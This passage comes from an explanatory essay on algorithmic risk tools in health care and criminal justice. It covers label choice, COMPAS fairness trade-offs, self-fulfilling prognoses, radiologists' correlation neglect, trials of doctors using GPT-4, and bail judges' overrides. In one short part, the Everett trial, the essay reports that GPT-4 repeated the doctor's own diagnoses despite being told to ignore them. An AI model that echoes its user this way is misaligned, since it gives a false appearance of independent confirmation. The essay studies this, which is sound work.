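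They then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label, which is the outcome a model learns to predict. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
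| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The programme exists partly to save money, so an insurer might reasonably use total cost as the label and want the patients in the first row. Choosing between the rows means deciding how much savings matter compared with illness, and the developer had made that decision before any doctor saw a score.

The doctors did little to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Picking patients at random within each band of risk scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference is small enough to be chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within the same bands would have given 26.9%. The doctors had the discretion to correct much of the problem, but nothing showed them the patients' predicted health.

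The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

### The COMPAS dispute

Developers who agree on a label can still disagree about what would make predictions of it fair. COMPAS, the commercial tool in the *Loomis* case, rates defendants from 1 to 10. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, ProPublica, 2016) compared the scores of defendants in Broward County with their records over the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had scores above the low-risk band. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had low scores.

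Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high score meant the same thing for both races, because similar shares of high-scoring Black and white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova showed that these two findings are compatible, and that one more or less guarantees the other. Her argument uses four quantities for any group of defendants:

- $p$ is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
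- $PPV$, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend.
- $FNR$, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders labelled low-risk.
- $FPR$, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders labelled high-risk, whatever the judge then does with them.

In a group of $N$ people, $pN$ reoffend, and the tool correctly labels $(1-FNR)\,pN$ of them high-risk. Correct labels make up a share $PPV$ of all high-risk labels, so the number of wrong ones is $(1-PPV)/PPV$ times as large. Dividing the wrong labels by the $(1-p)N$ people who don't reoffend gives

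$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\times(1-FNR)$$

If two groups have the same $PPV$ and the same $FNR$, their false positive rates can differ only if their base rates differ. For example, suppose two groups of 1,000 people both have a $PPV$ of 60% and an $FNR$ of 30%.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffend and labelled high-risk | 350 | 140 |
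| All labelled high-risk | 583 | 233 |
| Wrongly labelled high-risk | 233 | 93 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 12% |

The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool produces no false positives. Otherwise someone has to choose a standard. A judge can use $PPV$ to decide how seriously to take a high-risk label. The false positive rate matters more to a defendant who will not reoffend, because it is the probability that the tool will label him high-risk anyway.

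In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants while keeping $PPV$ equal would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders. A court could instead use a higher cut-off for Black defendants, but then it would treat people with the same predicted risk differently. Under the threshold rule, that amounts to weighing false positives against false negatives differently for each race.

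Which scores count as "high risk" depends on a view about harms. Critics also objected that ProPublica had set the bar too low, at scores above 4, and suggested 7, but the gap persists at 7. Chouldechova adds that, where courts use such tools, a missed reoffender is estimated to be between 2.6 and 15 or more times as harmful as a false alarm. By the threshold formula, those ratios imply acting once the risk reaches about 28% and 6% respectively, which favours a low bar.

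*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in ProPublica's data that had inflated the overall reoffending rate to 45.1%, when the correct figure was 36.2%. The mistake hardly affected the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands. Chouldechova's base rates come from the same data and are probably too high, though her algebra doesn't depend on them. The gap between her base rates may partly reflect whom the police catch.

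### High risk and likely to benefit

Risk can be the wrong thing to predict even when the predictions are accurate and fair by any of these standards. A decision should be based on the difference that acting would make. Suppose treatment would cut one patient's risk of a stroke from 40% to 38% and another's from 20% to 10%. If a hospital had one place and ranked patients by risk, it would treat the first patient, although the second would gain five times as much. This problem doesn't arise in the earlier example of a drug that cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion, because the people at highest risk gain most.

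Two defendants might have the same risk score, a 40% chance of missing court, one because he forgets appointments and the other because he plans to leave the state. A text reminder would probably be enough for the first man but useless for the second.

In 2015 Kleinberg, Mullainathan and two co-authors argued that many policy problems need only a prediction. Their example was whether to carry an umbrella, which depends on the chance of rain and has no effect on it. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no real policy problem like this. A higher bail, for instance, can make a defendant more likely to reoffend. Testing for a heart attack comes closer, because the test doesn't change whether the patient is having one. Even there, Mullainathan and Obermeyer had to compare hospital shifts to find out whether testing helped high-risk patients.

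Existing treatment can also distort the risks themselves. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to be readmitted. These patients did better because they were more likely to go to intensive care. If a hospital had given them less care because of their low scores, it would have removed the reason the scores were low.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows how such harm can escape notice. In its example, a hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because the treatment has side effects. The hospital builds a model of six-month survival and gives radiotherapy only to the patients likely to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond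 better to it. The following example uses invented numbers.

| | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Survival when everyone got radiotherapy (the model's prediction) | 70% | 50% |
| Survival without radiotherapy | 70% | 30% |
| Survival under the new policy | 70% | 30% |

The policy takes treatment away from every patient who was benefiting from it, yet the model now seems better at telling patients apart. A common measure of this is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. If the two groups are the same size, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70.

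Comparing predicted with actual survival would reveal a change, because the model predicts 50% for the second group and only 30% survive. But good policies also cause mismatches. If doctors give an effective drug to everyone with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of them have one, which makes the model look less accurate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model whose predictions match outcomes both before and after its introduction has either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. Their proof covers a simple case, with one yes-or-no characteristic and a hospital that had previously treated everyone or nobody. They recommend giving the model to randomly chosen clinicians and comparing how their patients fare, which doesn't depend on those assumptions.

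A self-fulfilling prediction can also stop doctors from learning. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. Stem-cell transplant patients fall below that threshold, so they stop getting ECMO. If the technology then improves enough to save them, the hospital won't find out. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight, when retraining a model, to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis. That only works if some doctors have overridden the model, so overrides can provide useful evidence even when they don't help the patient.

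### Against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues combine these objections into a case against a class of tools. They define "predictive optimisation" as using machine learning to predict an individual's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. Software that detects tumours in scans falls outside the definition, because any tumour is already there. They chose eight prominent examples of predictive optimisation, including COMPAS and the kind of tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, and looked for seven flaws in each.

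Four of the seven problems are that the tools predict risk instead of benefit, use poor stand-ins for the outcome, learn from the wrong population and have different error rates for different groups. Another is that people's lives are hard to predict. A model with two inputs did almost as well as COMPAS, which had 137. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had an AUC of 0.63 in an independent study, although its maker had claimed at least 0.76.

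The remaining two concern how people respond. Defendants need explanations and appeals to contest a score, and providing them uses up much of the time and money the tool was supposed to save. People may also change their behaviour to get a better score. A proposal to allocate donated kidneys by predicted years of life failed partly because it would have rewarded patients whose kidneys stopped working when they were young.

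Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every example. They conclude that such tools are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to justify them before use, rather than critics having to prove harm afterwards. The justification should be stronger where the stakes are high and the person has no alternative, as with detention before trial.

The pattern is less striking than it sounds, since much of the evidence is circumstantial or comes from similar tools. Most of the flaws also apply to judges. A judge who detains people with long arrest records is using arrests as a proxy for crime, and she is no better than the tool at telling who would come to court if sent a text reminder. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed tool may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. They suggest alternatives such as simple published categories or helping defendants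 get to court. For bail, their argument gives a court good reason to try reminders before buying a risk tool, but it doesn't show that an unaided judge would do better than the tool.

### When an audit can expose the choices

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, agree with much of the criticism. They call the people who build an algorithm its "Achilles' heel", because those people choose the outcome, the possible inputs and the training data. But they see an advantage in developers having to make each choice explicitly, because an investigator with the right records can then examine it. A judge also has some outcome in mind and gives some facts more weight than others, but she may not know which outcome or which facts, and nobody can rerun her past cases with a different aim.

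The spending case supports them. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the bias to its source because they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the outcome it was trained to predict. They could then train it to predict a different outcome and measure the effect. They say that without such access, researchers can only guess at causes. ProPublica was in that position with COMPAS. It had scores and later records that revealed unequal error rates, but Northpointe kept its calculations secret, so ProPublica couldn't see what caused the unequal rates.

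An audit also needs a better measure of what people care about than the label the tool was trained to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues could check predicted spending against blood tests and diagnoses. Court records contain no equivalent for crimes that police never solved, so even an auditor with full access to a tool trained on arrests couldn't tell how far its scores misstate the danger people pose.

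Someone must then be able and willing to act on the findings. The manufacturer in the spending case cooperated, but a hospital that buys a tool usually can't retrain it. Wang and colleagues add that correcting a score doesn't change its causes, and a new label doesn't by itself address the reasons Black patients receive less care. In the COMPAS dispute, both sides had access to the same scores and outcomes but still disagreed about which errors should be equal.

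## Whether clinicians combine AI predictions well with what they know

A doctor who sees an AI prediction has to combine it with her own view of the patient. The usual argument for leaving this to her is that she has contextual information, meaning facts about the case that the tool lacks. For example, a white patch on a chest X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. Pneumonia is a likely explanation if the patient has had a persistent cough, and cancer becomes more likely if he hasn't. A tool that uses only the image can't take the cough into account.

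A doctor who combined the AI's predictions well with her own knowledge would do better than either she or the AI does alone. Suppose she is right about 75% of patients by herself and 85% with the AI's help, while the AI alone is right about 90%. The AI has helped her, but her patients would have done better if she had copied its answers.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how well 227 professional radiologists combined AI predictions with what they knew. (The lead author, Nikhil Agarwal of MIT, is not the Ajay Agrawal who argues for dividing prediction from judgement.) Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. They read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients at Stanford. For each possible finding, they gave a probability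 and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

The researchers showed the radiologists either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The predictions came from CheXpert, a model trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It uses only the image and gives a probability for each finding.

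Most participants read the cases of 60 different patients, 15 in each of the four conditions. Another 33, from a Vietnamese hospital group, read the same 60 cases in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. Another 35 read 50 cases without the AI and then read them again with it. In these last two groups, the researchers could compare the same person's view of the same patient with and without the prediction.

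Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors follow up only some patients, so the selective labels problem arises here too. The researchers therefore asked five experienced chest specialists at Mount Sinai to read every case with its clinical history. They counted a finding as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%. Accuracy here means agreement with that panel, which could be wrong. The panel also had clinical histories that CheXpert lacked, which put the AI at a disadvantage. The main results held under several other standards, including one limited to cases where the panel's judgement was clear.

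CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranked patients, was 0.85. A formula that combined the radiologists' probabilities with the AI's reached 0.88, which was better than 86% of the radiologists. The radiologists therefore knew something that the AI's predictions didn't reflect, though by this measure the possible gain over the AI alone was modest.

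Seeing the clinical history brought the radiologists' probabilities about 4% closer to the panel's verdicts. Seeing the AI's predictions made no significant difference to that gap on average, even though it moved the radiologists' answers 18% closer to the predictions. Readings also took about 4% longer with the predictions.

### Where the predictions helped and where they did harm

The average effect on accuracy was close to zero because the AI made some readings better and others worse. Seeing CheXpert's prediction made radiologists more accurate when it put the probability of a finding near zero, but less accurate when the probability was in the middle of the range. The predictions also tended to make radiologists more accurate if they had been unsure and less accurate if they had been confident that a finding was absent.

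Someone who combined evidence correctly would not do worse on average with more of it, since she could always ignore a useless prediction. Agarwal and colleagues considered two mistakes that might explain the harm. One is giving the AI's prediction too much weight relative to one's own reading (automation bias) or too little (automation neglect). The other is treating the prediction and one's own reading as independent evidence when both are based on the same facts (correlation neglect). A radiologist's reading and CheXpert's prediction come from the same X-ray, so the same shadow will often affect both.

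Suppose a patient has an even chance of having a disease. The radiologist's reading favours the disease by 4 to 1, and so does the AI's. If the two readings are independent, she should multiply the ratios, which gives odds of 16 to 1, or a 94% chance of disease. If both rest entirely on the same shadow, the AI's reading adds nothing, and the odds stay at 4 to 1, or an 80% chance.

The difference matters if the treatment is dangerous enough that it should be given only when the probability of disease is at least 90%, which means that treating a healthy patient is nine times as bad as missing a sick one. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice will estimate 94% and treat, although the true probability is 80% and she should wait. In practice, the AI's reading and the radiologist's usually overlap only in part. In this example, she would be right to treat if the AI's reading added evidence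 of at least 2.25 to 1 beyond what she had already seen.

### How the radiologists updated their views

To find out which mistakes the radiologists made, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how they reached their final probabilities:

$$\ln(\text{final odds}) = b\,\ln L + d\,\ln(\text{odds from her own reading})$$

Here $L$, the strength of the AI's evidence, is how many times more likely the AI is to give that prediction when the finding is present than when it is absent. Someone who combines the evidence correctly has $b = d = 1$ and adjusts $L$ for what she has already seen in the X-ray. Automation bias means $b$ is greater than $d$, and automation neglect means $b$ is smaller. Correlation neglect means using $L$ without the adjustment.

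In the version that best fitted the data, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight ($b$ = 0.26) than their own ($d$ = 0.88). They also treated the two as independent, making no adjustment for overlap.

These two mistakes can offset each other. With the estimated weights, the radiologist in the example above would end up at 83% instead of 94%, so she would correctly hold off on treatment. Automation neglect alone does no harm if she weighs her own reading correctly, because she moves in the right direction but not far enough, and any resulting change in her decision is an improvement.

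Correlation neglect can do harm even when a radiologist hardly reacts to the AI, because it can move her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a finding, and she puts one patient's probability at 60% while the AI puts it at 30%. Because 30% is above the usual 10%, the AI's prediction looks like evidence that the finding is present. But the AI usually gives a probability above 30% for X-rays that a radiologist rates at 60%. Among those it puts at 30%, perhaps only 45% of patients have the finding, so she should lower her estimate to 45%. With the estimated weights, she would instead raise it to 67%. If her threshold for acting was 65%, seeing the AI's prediction would change her decision from correct to incorrect.

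The radiologists behaved this way. When CheXpert's prediction was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised the probabilities they gave, on average, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them. The table groups their unaided readings by the evidence the AI's prediction added after the researchers accounted for the overlap.

| What the AI's prediction was worth | Share of readings | Effect of seeing it |
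|---|---|---|
| At least as much as it seemed | 25.1% | 9.5 points closer to the panel |
| Less than it seemed, but in the same direction | 52.4% | 3.2 points further away |
| The opposite of what it seemed | 22.5% | 4.2 points further away |

The three effects, weighted by their shares, add up to almost nothing, which matches the overall result. Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI's prediction was close to zero, which made them more accurate. This doesn't fit a possibility Agarwal and colleagues considered, that radiologists raise their estimates but refuse to lower them, perhaps for fear of being sued.

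The estimates are averages, but 48% of radiologists improved with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite one reanalysis in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would improve, and another that found larger gains among radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy. The researchers registered the main comparisons before the experiment but not the model behind the estimates, so the estimates deserve somewhat less confidence than the finding that AI help made no difference on average.

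### Giving each case to a radiologist or to the AI

If radiologists use predictions badly, a hospital might do better by sometimes withholding them. Agarwal and colleagues looked for the best policy for a hospital that runs the AI first, at almost no cost, and then either accepts its answer or sends the X-ray to a radiologist, with or without the prediction. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 a patient. They inferred how bad each type of error was from the radiologists' recommendations, which typically treated a false positive as half as bad as a false negative. By the threshold formula, that means acting once the risk reaches 33%.

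The results below are for airspace opacity, in which something other than air fills part of the lung. If a missed case costs less than about $100, the AI should decide nearly every case, because a radiologist's time costs more than the mistakes she would prevent. As the cost of a missed case rises, the hospital should send more X-rays to radiologists, up to about 51%. Most of those should go to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's prediction. The AI should decide the X-rays that aren't sent to radiologists, mainly those where its prediction is close to zero.

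The most accurate of these policies reduced the harm from errors compared with having unaided radiologists read everything, and it saved $4.90 of the $10 spent on each patient. In Rambachan's simulation of bail decisions, the safest gains similarly came from automating the clearest cases.

Withholding the AI's prediction from radiologists makes sense only because they make mistakes when combining it with their own evidence. If they combined the two perfectly, they would see the prediction for every case they read. The AI would still decide some cases alone to save their time. Even if a missed case cost $10,000, it would decide 21% of cases alone, because the radiologist would have reached the same decision.

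The policy may be harder to apply in a hospital than in the calculation, which covers one finding at a time. A radiologist who opens an X-ray to check for an enlarged heart will also see the lungs, so letting the AI decide about the lungs may save her little time. She may also realise that the hospital sends her only the X-rays on which the AI is uncertain, and read them differently.

### When people follow wrong advice

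Research on automation bias seems to suggest the opposite. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

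| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These are large drops, and even very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But the figures compare good advice with bad advice, so they don't show how well the same people would have done without advice. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which also gave the readers a reason to trust the system. Someone who knew nothing else about it could reasonably expect it to be right about 92% of the time, but it was right in 28 of the next 40 cases, or 70%.

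A doctor can follow wrong advice from an AI without giving its advice too much weight. Suppose she is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and she can't tell which cases it gets wrong. Her best policy is always to follow it. Every mistake she then makes will be one of the AI's, and a researcher who looked only at those cases would conclude that she was badly biased. To tell whether she relies on the AI too much, the researcher also has to count the mistakes she avoids by following it.

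Doctors would sometimes agree with a wrong AI even without seeing its suggestions, because the same cases mislead both. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured this by running an AI in the background of consultations where the doctor couldn't see it. When its leading suggestions were wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis still matched one of them 39% of the time, compared with 56% when doctors could see the suggestions. Only the 17-point difference might reflect automation bias, and it was not statistically significant. Because doctors and AI can make the same mistakes independently, an AI's agreement should give a doctor little reassurance in a difficult case.

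*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI advice more often, and that people defer more when advice is harder to verify. It also describes a simulation in which 223 healthcare professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice.

Differences in design may help explain why the two radiology experiments had such different results. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, professionals saw a probability beside an X-ray they could read themselves, and they gave the probability too little weight. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, participants saw a single proposed answer from a system that had been right every time so far, and many adopted it. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show which of these features mattered.

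Doctors in ordinary practice may copy AI output less than these experiments suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't.

### Doctors with language models

A large language model can propose diagnoses, give reasons and answer questions, so a doctor might find it easier to combine with her own thinking than a bare probability. The first well-known trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), had discouraging results. In late 2023, the researchers gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and the others could use only the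 references.

Markers who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, though in only three runs through the six cases and with a prompt that the researchers had carefully refined, while the physicians had to write their own. Still, physicians scored little better with GPT-4 than without it, even though it outperformed them when used alone.

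Later trials have mostly found larger benefits.

| Trial | Model | Participants and cases | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 50 physicians, six written cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | GPT-4 with a custom prompt | 70 physicians, the same six cases | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| Trial reported by LUMS | GPT-4o | 58 physicians trained in using AI | 43% | 71% | – |
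| Cusacovich and colleagues | GPT-4o | 13 family doctors, 260 simulated consultations | 62% | 75% | – |

The percentages in the first three rows are scores for diagnostic reasoning. The last row shows the percentage of consultations in which one of the doctor's diagnoses (she could give up to three) was correct.

In *From tool to teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the problem in the 2024 trial by instructing GPT-4 to analyse each case separately from the doctor, then list where the two agreed and disagreed and comment on each diagnosis. Doctors who gave their own analysis first scored 75% without AI and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis, though some of that improvement may reflect a second look at the case. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, which wasn't significantly different from the 82%. The AI alone averaged 87%, which wasn't significantly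 different from the scores of the doctors it helped.

The order also affected the AI's answers. Everett and colleagues had told the model to disregard the doctor's diagnoses when forming its own. But in a sample of cases where the doctor answered first, the AI's list included all three of her diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Some of that agreement therefore came from the AI repeating what the doctor had typed, and a doctor who treats it as a second opinion counts her own judgement twice. Nearly all the participants said that seeing the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their own lists.

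The trial with the largest gain took place in Pakistan. All 58 physicians had 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to recognise its mistakes, according to LUMS, the Lahore university where some of the researchers work. Physicians scored 71% with GPT-4o and 43% without it. Since both groups were trained, the difference is due to GPT-4o access, not to the training. The physicians without AI also scored far lower than the Americans in the other trials, so they had more room to improve.

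Less experienced people may gain even more from AI. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 medical students. Students with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In one case, a rare blood vessel disease, 85% of the students with the model got the diagnosis right and none of the others did.

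Cusacovich and colleagues used spoken consultations instead of written cases. The AI listened to the doctor question a simulated patient and displayed suggestions during the conversation. Doctors using the AI listed the correct diagnosis among their answers more often, but the increase in how often their first choice was correct, from 48% to 57%, could have been due to chance. The doctors working without AI also had no reference materials, which made them easier to outperform than doctors in a real clinic. One of the three researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the product.

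The benefits of AI assistance may extend beyond diagnosis. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* describes a trial in which 92 physicians answered questions about how to manage patients in five written cases. According to NEJM Journal Watch, physicians with GPT-4 did significantly better than those with only their usual references.

These trials show that language models can help doctors, but neither of the two that also scored the AI alone found that doctors using it did better than the AI alone. The result may be different on a ward. In a written case, someone has already examined the patient and decided which facts to include, and the doctor and the AI read the same text. The doctor has no contextual information to add, so she can do better than the AI only by reasoning better. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are also old models now, and a stronger model would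 be harder to improve on when the doctor and the AI have the same facts.

### Across many kinds of task

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between options, as in diagnosis, while tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, showed gains.

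Combining people with AI tended to beat either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. One plausible explanation is that people who are better at a task are also better at noticing when to disregard the AI. If so, a doctor's involvement could become less valuable as AI improves, unless she has facts that the AI lacks.

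Matching the better of the two is a demanding standard, because a hospital may not know in advance whether its doctors or its AI are more accurate with its own patients. A combination slightly worse than the more accurate one could still be a sensible choice if it avoids relying on the less accurate one. Most of the experiments also involved tasks outside medicine, and they were published before the recent trials with language models.

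### What display and training can change

The same advice can affect doctors differently depending on its format. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats.

| Format of the advice | Accuracy of GPT-4's advice | Radiologists' gain over no AI |
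|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first, 80% for all five | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 points |

Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis most often when the AI gave a list of alternatives, even though a list reminds the doctor that other diagnoses are possible. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, they gave it as their own answer between 63% and 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. With a single diagnosis or step-by-step reasoning, they followed a wrong diagnosis between 25% and 31% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that seeing the reasoning helps doctors find errors in it. But the step-by-step advice was also right more often than the single diagnosis.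 When the researchers looked only at cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong, the step-by-step format no longer had a significant advantage.

Training could help with correlation neglect, but only if it teaches clinicians how to combine the AI's predictions with their own judgement. Agarwal and colleagues explained to their radiologists how the AI worked and how accurate it was, and showed them 50 example X-rays with its predictions. A radiologist could learn from this roughly how far to trust the AI in general, but not what a prediction of 30% means for an X-ray that she would have rated at 60%. To learn that, she would have to compare many of her own readings with the AI's and with the outcomes.

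Teaching doctors just to trust AI more could lead to worse decisions. In the example with two readings of 4 to 1, the radiologist stayed below the 90% threshold because she gave the AI too little weight. If a course persuaded her to give it full weight but she still assumed its reading was independent of her own, her estimate would rise from 83% to 93% and she would treat a patient she shouldn't.

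A hospital could instead have software combine the two predictions. The radiologist would enter her own probability before seeing the AI's, and a formula based on past cases would merge them, allowing for overlap in the information behind them. Her estimate would still reflect what she knew about the patient, and she or the patient could still set the threshold. Agarwal and colleagues warn that people might report their beliefs strategically. For instance, a radiologist who expected the formula to lower her 60% estimate to 45% might enter 80%.

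## Whether judges who depart from a risk score add knowledge, values or error

Judges often depart from risk tools. In the large mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, bail judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge went against the PSA's recommendation in just over 30% of cases. The tools leave room for improvement. *Man and machine* cites a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The paper adds that there is little evidence on when overrides improve or worsen decisions.

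A judge who overrides a tool may know something about the defendant that isn't in the tool's data. She may accept the risk score but weigh the possible errors differently from whoever wrote the rule for acting on it. Or she may be wrong about the risk. The court file seldom shows which explanation is right, but each implies something different about the people she releases.

### Telling knowledge, values and error apart

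Suppose three judges each hear 100 similar cases. Researchers compare each judge with a rule that releases the same number of people as she does, starting with those who have the lowest risk scores.

| Judge | People released | Of those, how many offend | How many would offend if the rule released the same number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 10 | 12 |
| B | 90 | 15 | 15 |
| C | 80 | 16 | 12 |

Judge A picks safer people to release than the rule does, so she probably knows something that the scores leave out. Judge B does as well as the rule would at her release rate. If the tool's designers recommended releasing only 80 people, she would be overriding the tool because she has a higher threshold for detention, not because she sees the risks differently. Researchers who didn't match the release rates might wrongly conclude that she predicted badly, since 15 of the people she released offended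 and only 12 of the rule's 80 would have.

Judge C's record is harder to interpret. She may be misjudging the risk, or she may have an aim that the count of offences leaves out, such as keeping parents with their children. Looking at whom she treats differently, and how consistently, can help distinguish the two. If she is always more lenient to sole carers, she is probably applying a value. If she detains more people for a few days after a shocking crime by somebody else, she is making an error, because neither her aims nor the defendants have changed. Consistency doesn't make a value legitimate, though, since a judge could be consistently harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same risk.

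All these comparisons measure the net effect of a judge's overrides. A judge who spots ten real broken legs and wrongly sees ten others could do as well as the rule overall, and her total would not show that half of her overrides were good.

### Bail judges in a mid-Atlantic city

Angelova and colleagues applied this kind of comparison to 37,855 cases that 62 judges heard between October 2016 and March 2020. The city had developed its own tool and tested it on local defendants. For each defendant, the judge saw a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The tool recommended detention for everyone who scored 6 for a new arrest, about 16% of cases.

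The judges did pay attention to the tool. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where its recommendation switched from release to detention. But a recommendation can influence judges for reasons other than the information in it, as Albright found in Kentucky.

To get round the selective labels problem, the researchers compared judges who worked similar shifts and so saw similar defendants. Among the defendants whom the tool recommended releasing, some judges released four-fifths and others nearly all. For this group, the researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate (the share of released people who missed court or had a new arrest) against her release rate and drew a straight line through the points. From the line's value at a 100% release rate, they estimated that 13.8% of the group would have missed court or had a new arrest if the court had released them all. They repeated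 this for other cut-offs to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's own release rate.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm on this measure, and Angelova and colleagues report the same share in the journal version of the study. Misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. These shares are estimates for the whole group, and the figures for individual judges are mostly too noisy to identify who is in the 10%.

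The result depends on extending the line to a release rate of 100%, but many judges released nearly all low-scoring defendants, so the extension was short. The researchers also extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and calculated the best and worst cases for the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

An estimated 69% of judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to detain. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7% if every defendant had been released. If both figures are right, the detained defendants were lower-risk on average than the released ones. But the 14.7% could easily be a point or two too low, which would be enough to reverse that conclusion. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is more secure.

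### Could the judges have had other aims?

The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate, so a difference in thresholds can't explain these results, but a difference in aims might. The law in this city requires bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. A judge may nonetheless care more about violence than about missed hearings, or she may want to keep some defendants out of jail regardless of the law.

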